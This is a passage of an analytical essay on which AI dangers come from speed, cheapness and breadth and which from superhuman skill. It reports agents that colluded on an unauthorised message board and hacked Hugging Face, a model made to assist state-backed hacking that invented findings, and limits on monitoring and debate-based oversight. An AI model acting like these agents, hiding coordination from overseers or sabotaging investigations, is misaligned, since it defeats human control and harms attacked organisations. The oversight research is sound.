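Thirtyfold speed gives only sevenfold progress because each hour of thought comes with a thirtieth of the computing power. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a researcher with a tenth of the usual computing power would work at 40% of the usual pace, and one with a thirtieth at 22%. (Their formula gives 26% for a thirtieth, which would make the gain nearly eightfold.) For quality, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company of only its best people would progress 6.25 times faster than one of its median people. Real companies already have some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root of that figure, a gain of 2.5 times.

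On these guesses, speed contributes most as long as the AI is no better than the best human researcher, and quality contributes most above that level. They expect their superhuman AI researcher to make research 25 times faster and their superintelligent one to make it 250 times faster. The requirements for speed and number of copies are the same for both, so the whole tenfold difference comes from doing better research.

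Most of the gain would come from *research taste*, which is skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in interpreting results. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to an improvement. Faster coders can prepare the experiments sooner, but the chips can still run only 100. A researcher with better taste might choose 100 experiments of which 15 lead to an improvement, and the company would progress three times as fast on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this to answer an objection based on Amdahl's Law. Even if half of the work goes no faster, research can more than double in speed if each experiment is worth more.

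In *best-of-N* terms, taste is a verifier that screens ideas before the experiments and uses fewer resources than running them. The eight friends thought that better choice of experiments alone would make the company of best people 3.25 times faster than the company of median ones. Eight is a tiny sample, and people may remember a star colleague's good choices more easily than the bad ones.

Taste also matters because an AI with better taste could find better algorithms, which could produce an AI with still better taste. AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around this loop and asked what would happen if only taste improved, while the number of chips and the speed of coding stayed fixed. The answer depends on whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

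In the median case it does not. Each doubling of the speed of research takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as the *AI 2027* forecast assumed, with each doubling taking about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, a figure invented for this example, the later ones add up as follows:

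| Each doubling takes | Time to 32 times the speed | Time to 1,024 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 45 months | 156 months |
| As long as the last | 30 months | 60 months |
| 30% less time than the last | 17 months | 19 months |

In the last row, the total would never exceed 20 months however many doublings there were, so only something outside the calculation, such as a limit on how good taste can be, could stop the process. In the first row, research still speeds up, but more and more gradually. The full model is faster than this because it adds growing computing power and some help from automated coding.

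The simulations disagree so much partly because taste is hard to measure. AI Futures Project estimated how quickly taste would improve based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Taste may be harder to train than those other skills, since a program can check code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile. The original researchers rejected the machine-learning papers despite their competent engineering, which suggests that AI's taste was still well behind its coding in 2026.

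### When intelligence has to wait

Amodei discusses the same limits for science in general in *Machines of Loving Grace*, under the name *marginal returns to intelligence*. He suggests asking how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, and what else it would need. More intelligence may help little if something else is missing, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes.

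Some tasks depend on slow physical processes. A biologist who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for cells and animals to grow. Other tasks lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few experimental results to choose between them, and cleverer physicists might not do much better without a bigger accelerator. People can also cause delays, for example through the rules for clinical trials or reluctance to change habits. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.

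Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back at first but matter less as AI finds ways around some of them, such as replacing slow animal experiments with laboratory tests. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speedup from millions of AIs that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, so he too expects most of the extra thinking to be wasted.

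A better thinker can save time by needing fewer experiments, even when no one can shorten them. Suppose the chemist needs ten rounds to develop a molecule, each consisting of 30 days of thought followed by a laboratory test. One AI thinks 100 times faster but needs the same ten rounds. Another thinks at her speed but learns so much from each test that it needs only three rounds.

| | Each test takes 30 days | Each test takes 1 day |
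|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 600 days | 310 days |
| Faster AI | 303 days | 13 days |
| Better AI | 180 days | 93 days |
| AI that is both faster and better | 91 days | 4 days |

The better AI finishes first when tests are slow, and the faster one when they are quick. Much of AI research is like the right-hand column because many programs can be tested within a day, though training a large model can take months. Drug development is closer to the left-hand column, or has even slower tests. If a drug is meant to prevent a disease over ten years, even an ideal researcher who chose the right molecule on the first try would need about ten years to prove that it worked, unless she could find an earlier sign that reliably predicted the result.

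## What dangers need only speed, low cost and breadth?

Much serious harm requires no more than expert skill. Such harm is rarer than it could be because experts are scarce and expensive, and few of them want to hurt anyone. A machine like System A, which never does better work than the best expert, could remove that limit by making expert work fast, cheap and available to anyone.

### Thirty targets at once

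In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

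Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

The AI gave the hackers an advantage in speed and cost, but its work showed no sign of superhuman quality. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use, and its own programming mainly connected those tools to the model. In one respect the AI did worse than a good human hacker, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims.

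Hacking suits *best-of-N* because attackers can easily check many of the results, for example by trying a stolen password. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation he breaks into can also ignore his failures. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in experts' time and has a 5% chance of success. A budget of $200,000 buys 20 attacks and, on average, one success. If AI makes each attack ten times cheaper but half as likely to succeed, the same budget buys 200 attacks and, on average, five successes.

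Anthropic's report is limited evidence because the company could see only what happened on its own systems, and no outsider has confirmed its estimate of how much of the work the AI did. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run more controlled tests. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

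In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models already have stronger successors.

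With only ten attempts, luck may explain part of the difference between three successes and six. But in a long attack, doing ordinary steps slightly more reliably can also make success much more likely. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%.

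AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that a higher limit would probably have improved their results. Cheaper computing could therefore raise an existing model's success rate.

### Do the usual defences still work?

Critics could reply that defenders already know how to stop known methods. AISI's results don't contradict this, because its simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI says its tests don't show how the models would do against defended real-world systems, and plans to add active defences to future tests.

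The GTG-1002 campaign partly supports the reply. As far as Anthropic could confirm, most of the 30 or so targets kept the hackers out. But the group broke into some valuable targets with familiar tools, so organisations that can afford good security don't always have it. Defences mainly lower an attacker's chance of success. In the example above, security that cut the chance from 5% to 0.5% would cancel the tenfold fall in the cost of an attack.

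Defenders can also use AI. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the attack. There is also good evidence that defenders can find security flaws much faster than before. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding them, and Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them.

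A security fix protects nobody until programmers review it and organisations install it. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, the number of proposed changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Defenders may face the same shortage of reviewers, while an attacker can use a new tool without asking colleagues for approval or worrying much about what it breaks. Both sides gain speed, but delays will probably cancel more of the defenders' gain.

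### Too fast for people to intervene

Speed can also be dangerous because it can do damage before anyone can react. Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than his masters, is the extreme case. If a guard takes a minute to read a message and reply, the prisoner has almost two years to plan what to write next. He can think through every likely answer and discard the plans that would fail, so he doesn't need to be cleverer than the guard.

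The guards still control what leaves the house. They can study each piece of advice as long as they like before acting on it. Years of thought also may not help a prisoner who knows too little about the world outside. But if the guards check everything, they can use his advice only as fast as they can check it, so they lose most of the benefit of his speed. Vinge saw a similar problem with building strict rules into a machine. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

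Financial markets have already moved too fast for people to intervene. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a computer program sold about 35,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 13 minutes. The contracts were worth roughly $1.9 billion. High-speed trading programs at first bought them, then began selling them, often to one another. Soon few offers to buy remained. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index, fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

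Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the company that owned the futures exchange, told a Senate committee that at the worst moment the price of the contracts fell by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. A person needs about half that time just to press a button when a light comes on. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed.

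People still disagree about what caused this *flash crash*. Speed can't be the whole explanation, since the large sale lasted long enough for a person to have noticed it. But the crash didn't require any program to trade better than a good human trader. Simple programs made it worse by reacting to one another faster than anyone could follow.

The five-second pause is also good evidence that defences can work at machine speed. The exchange had decided in advance what a dangerous fall looked like and left the response to a simple program. Pausing was much easier for the exchange than it would be for a hospital or a power grid, because the exchange could stop all trading in the contracts on its own system and a five-second pause did little harm.

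### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

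Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the agents sent the messages in less than a week. That is about seven a minute, day and night. At one minute per message, a person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read them all.

According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators said that reading everything themselves would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, and found it unreliable for this kind of work. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught it.

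Defenders did gain the same speed here, but they couldn't fully trust the AI reviewers that provided it, and checking the reviewers' work takes time that they were meant to save. As with the exchange, a simpler rule might have worked better, such as automatically shutting down any agent that used an unauthorised message board, whatever it wrote there. But someone would have had to foresee the problem, and the behaviour of 1,200 agents is harder to monitor than a price.

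Speed and numbers don't explain why the agents did something nobody intended. One slow agent with the same aims would still have been a problem, though people would have had a better chance of reading its messages in time. Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Greenblatt's worry is easier to test than that personal impression. He expects future investigations to be harder because investigators will have more reason to suspect that the AI helping them is sabotaging the work.

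### Expert help for people who aren't experts

Breadth could increase the number of people able to do harm. Suppose 10,000 experts know how to cause a certain disaster, and one person in a million would want to. If experts are as malicious as anyone else, there is about a 1% chance that any of them wants to. If a machine gave the same ability to 100 million people, about 100 of them would want to use it. The machine wouldn't need more knowledge than the experts, but it would have to cover every field the task required. AI companies treat help with entirely new weapons as a separate danger, with its own thresholds.

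Knowing what to do may not be enough to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

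The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, they also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have made no difference, or even slightly lowered a beginner's chances, but it probably didn't triple them.

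AI seemed most useful for growing cells in the laboratory. With it, 69% of people succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle equipment more easily by watching someone else do it.

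These results support the reply that faster advice doesn't by itself speed up physical work. A beginner still needs practice, and cells still take days to grow. The trial was also easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process.

But the trial doesn't measure current models, because most of it took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. No comparable trial seems to have tested the models of 2026. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never gave it a picture. A trained biologist working outside her speciality might gain more than a beginner, because she could ask better questions and recognise more wrong answers.

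The need for physical work also doesn't limit harm that can be done entirely by computer. GTG-1002's hacking didn't require a laboratory, and neither did the automated trading in the flash crash.

### When expert work becomes cheap

High prices also protect people, because if an operation takes a billion dollars' worth of computing, only governments and very large companies can attempt it. Genewein and colleagues expect such prices to fall through *cognitive industrialization*, in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a commodity with many interchangeable suppliers, just as factories turned many handmade goods into cheap, standard products. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving.

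The estimated fourfold yearly fall in running costs comes from multiplying the 1.5-fold gain from hardware by a threefold gain from better algorithms, then rounding down. The table shows how much the future cost of a billion-dollar workload depends on that rate.

| Years from now | Cost halves each year | Cost falls fourfold each year | Cost falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
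| 3 | $125 million | $16 million | $1 million |
| 6 | $16 million | $244,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $977,000 | $954 | 10 cents |

The right-hand column is more plausible than it looks. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that found the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. But part of that fall comes from competition between companies, which can't keep cutting prices below cost for ever.

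The middle column could also be too optimistic. A decade-long trend can stop, though even five more years at this rate would bring the cost down to about $1 million. More advanced AI may need much more computing, and companies may use new chips for AI research or simulations instead of selling access to models. People may still have to do some of the work, and their pay would then set a minimum price.

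For attacks, the main caveat is that the calculation treats the work as fixed, while defenders keep changing what an attacker has to do. Genewein and colleagues point out that cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use far more of it. If a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars today cost $244,000 in six years, it would face the defences of that time, and it would fail if defenders had repaired the flaws it relied on.

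This makes known countermeasures a strong defence for regularly updated computers. They are much weaker for old, unmaintained machines, which an attacker could search for more cheaply every year. They may also be weaker against biological attacks. A software company can send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, so slow physical work can delay the defenders as well as the attacker.

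## What dangers come from work beyond human ability?

The GTG-1002 hackers used tools that security teams already knew, so their targets could in principle have kept them out with enough staff and attention. An AI whose work is better than any person's could also cause harm that extra staff wouldn't prevent. It might find a way to cause harm that nobody has thought of, follow a plan nobody can foresee, or produce work nobody can judge.

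### What more time and more people can fix

Suppose a company's security team defends its network against a thousand known kinds of attack. If those attacks become ten times more common, the company can hire a team ten times as large. But if a machine invents a new kind of attack, the larger team will still be checking for the old ones. Extra people and time help only if someone on the team is able to find the new method and looks for it before an attacker uses it. The company can also prepare without knowing the method by keeping copies of its files on a disconnected disk, which will survive any attack that comes over the network.

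People may also be unable to predict the plans of a machine that is better than any expert. A club chess player can be confident that a top program will beat him, even if he doesn't know how. If he could predict all its moves, he could play them himself and be just as strong. With a week to think about each move, he would avoid many blunders but might still miss the idea behind a move like AlphaZero's queen retreat. Extra time is enough only when the position is simple enough to work through completely. He could also win without predicting the program's moves if it had only its king left. Similarly, people don't need to predict a machine's plan if the machine can't get the money, equipment or access that any harmful plan would require.

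The drug company's chemists may not be able to judge whether System B's plan deserves a score of 120 or 20. On the invented scale, a research group can reach 130 in ten years, so it could probably judge the plan if the company waited. If a plan scored 200, there might be no group that could judge it.

Adding reviewers can even make the verdict less reliable. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of 101 reviewers will be right about 98% of the time. If the work is so misleading that each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A laboratory test would settle the matter for a molecule, whatever the reviewers thought, but there is no such test for a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

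### Where AI companies draw the line

Anthropic's safety policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model has *CB-1* capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. *CB-2* concerns weapons that nobody has made before. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It made the same judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, though "with some uncertainty".

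A CB-2 weapon would be new, but a model wouldn't need superhuman ability to help make one. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons, and it sets the threshold at a model that could functionally replace that talent. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the current wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. System C, which equals the best expert in every field but never does better, would therefore cross the threshold. The danger would come from giving many people help that very few can get now, so it depends partly on cost and access.

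OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line between two levels of dangerous capability. *High* capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Critical* ones could create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

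| Area | High | Critical, by one route | Critical, by the other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices make known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | Makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Invents and carries out new attack strategies when given only a goal |
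| AI self-improvement | Equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Is a superhuman research scientist | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model could qualify as Critical in several ways that don't require better work than experts can do, although the general definition sounds as if it requires that. In biology, it could qualify by making a known, regulated threat with no person involved, which is a matter of autonomy. In self-improvement, it could qualify through speed alone. OpenAI has good reasons to treat these as serious dangers, but a Critical rating alone doesn't show that a model has done something beyond human ability.

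### Why did GPT-6 Astra get a Critical rating?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model qualifies if it can, without human intervention, build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many "hardened real-world critical systems". A *zero-day exploit* is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't know about. A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only the goal.

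OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main tests. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common tools. They could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, although the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

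These results best support the claim of autonomy. Human researchers also find unknown browser flaws and turn them into working attacks, and OpenAI doesn't report how a human team did on the same targets. Astra found new flaws using an old method, searching source code. Its ability to run up to 64 subagents at once also contributed. If all of them had worked throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have done about 2,600 hours of work, more than a person does in a year.

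Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly a third of the cost per success. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though it may set a stricter standard for "hardened" than OpenAI does. Still, the rating seems to reflect Astra's ability to do expert work without a human expert, which is more dangerous because Astra is fast and cheap to run. The rating offers little evidence that Astra can do work beyond the ability of the best human hackers.

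Astra's results in biology show the difference between known and new threats more clearly. It scored 56% on questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, while 36 virologists averaged 22%. But it fell short of OpenAI's provisional Critical threshold on all four current tests of the skills needed to design something new. On one test, predicting how changes to a protein would affect it, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI therefore rated it High in biology. The company says it is hard to know where to set the threshold for three of the four tests, and it based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

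### How could people supervise a better expert?

Developers train most language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, this process will reward both, no matter how many hours they spend rating.

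Nobody can yet run a direct experiment on people training a generally superhuman model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman machine. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, first trained the small model on correct answers. It then answered new questions, making plenty of mistakes, and the large model trained on those answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They measured success as the

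share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. If it had learned to copy every one of its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, it would also have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

GPT-4 was trained on answers from a supervisor only about as good as GPT-2. On 22 sets of language tasks, it typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. When the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's, it recovered nearly 80%. GPT-4 seems to have already had much of the ability it needed, so the supervisor's answers mainly indicated which task to do.

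Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor, improved the chess results. When predicting which answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most worrying because reward models do the same task. When the gap between the models was large, the student also picked up more of its supervisor's errors as training went on.

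A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that a student's accuracy still depends on how accurate its weak supervisor is and how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy. Burns and colleagues also point out a weakness in the analogy with people. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who were good at these tasks, but human writing may contain nothing that resembles an ability no human has, which would make that ability harder to bring out.

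### Can weaker judges do better with help?

A different approach is to improve the judgment itself. In *debate*, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. This could help if each side exposes the other's mistakes, and if following an argument takes less skill than finding the answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants picked the statement they thought was true, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%,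 a change too small to be meaningful.

A coin toss would score 50%, so debate mostly freed people from a false belief and left them very uncertain. Each of the five experiments had only about a hundred people, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. When the researchers gave some votes more weight than others, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But in groups of similar AI judges, those that disagreed with the majority gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and adding AI judges didn't significantly improve the groups' accuracy.

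A judge with only one adviser may do worse as the adviser becomes more skilled. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. The advisers sometimes had to defend a wrong answer, and the stronger ones made the mistake harder to see.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy of the same model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree, and the weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the defence alone in three of five pairs of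 models. The critic made no clear difference in the other two. In one of the pairs that improved, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%.

In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a good critic of a program might supply an input that makes it fail. Finding that input may take great skill, but a mediocre programmer can run the program and see the failure. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judge tended to treat the critic's view as one more opinion. The first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and letting the two models reply to each other added almost nothing.

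Weaker judges may also find a debate harder to follow than a discussion aimed at agreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers settle their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with a debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. One risk is that both advisers will make the same mistake and agree on it, so the judge has no sign that anything is wrong.

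All these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges. They show that a judge can assess some work it couldn't have produced, but not how far this ability extends. Elasky and colleagues cite research on four games in which every method of supervision worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Is there much room above the best people?

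Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will far surpass people at some of the tasks that worry others most. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that people are already close to the limit at both tasks, because chance decides much of the outcome.

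Chance can limit how much better a machine's forecasts are than a person's. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Forecasters often measure error as the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an average error of 0.21, while someone who says 60% would have an average error of 0.22. Even a perfect machine would therefore reduce that person's error by less than 5%.

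Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said in February that its professional forecasters were ahead of AI and might stay ahead until mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasters, found that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate people it could find. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth.

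This went faster than Metaculus expected, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They said that AI wouldn't do much *better* than trained people, and if both were near the limit, one would expect a draw. A single cup also involves a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict contests. The questions governments most need answered are conditional, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI worse than top superforecasters at these.

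A weakness of this argument, though, is that the 70% in the example depends on what people can find out. If a forecaster discovers a document that raises the chance to 95%, the smallest possible average error falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes finding such information as AI's main advantage, since AI can do a week of its author's research in half an hour. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. With a large enough speed advantage, AI could therefore forecast more accurately than people now think possible.

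People have also underestimated the room for improvement before. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Anyone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have set the limit of reliable forecasting far too low.

The sceptics' doubts about AI persuasion have held up fairly well, since AI's lead over elite debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed. AI raised more money than professional canvassers, but people were giving away only part of a small bonus, which is a weak test of whether AI can persuade them to act against their interests. The sceptics' argument also applies only to fields where chance limits how well anyone can do. Chance does not decide whether a proof is valid or a program has a flaw, so AI could surpass people by much more in mathematics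 and hacking.

### Different dangers need different remedies

If the danger is too much expert work, it helps to limit how much of it AI does, how fast, and for whom. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and trained the model to refuse such requests from everyone else. In tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

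Limits on access can also keep a newly invented weapon away from most people who would use it, but they don't help an honest user who can't tell whether a brilliant plan is sound. She needs a better way to check it, such as a formal proof, a test of each step or a critic that can point to a specific fault.

Someone who can't check a piece of work can look at the record of whoever produced it. This suits forecasting, where people can count how often events given a 70% chance happen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British government has already used an AI forecasting company. But a good record justifies only limited trust. If a system has been right 300 times in a row, its true error rate could still be about 1%. That may be fine for choosing a supplier, but not for a decision that could kill millions of people. The record is also weak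 evidence of how well the system handles new kinds of questions, or questions whose answers never become known.

The hardest case is a machine that has both advantages. Suppose it produces 1,000 results a month, ten of which have a dangerous fault. Reviewers have time to check 50 results and notice only a fifth of the faults in them, because the work is beyond the reviewers' ability. Better methods would raise that share to nine-tenths.

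| Remedy | Results per month | Faults missed per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Better methods for the reviewers | 1,000 | 9.55 |
| A limit of 50 results | 50 | 0.4 |
| The limit and the better methods | 50 | 0.05 |
| An automatic checker that finds nine-tenths of faults | 1,000 | 1 |

Better methods alone barely help, because nobody looks at most of the results. The limit helps much more, but it requires the company to give up 95% of the machine's work, which a competitor may not do. As long as the reviewers stay the same, the pressure to skip their checks grows as the machine gets faster.

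An automatic checker avoids most of this conflict because it can keep up with the machine and can check an idea without any understanding of why it works, but few fields have one. Even in mathematics, Lean had confirmed fewer than half of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts by November. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no such checker, so they relied on a model they didn't fully trust.
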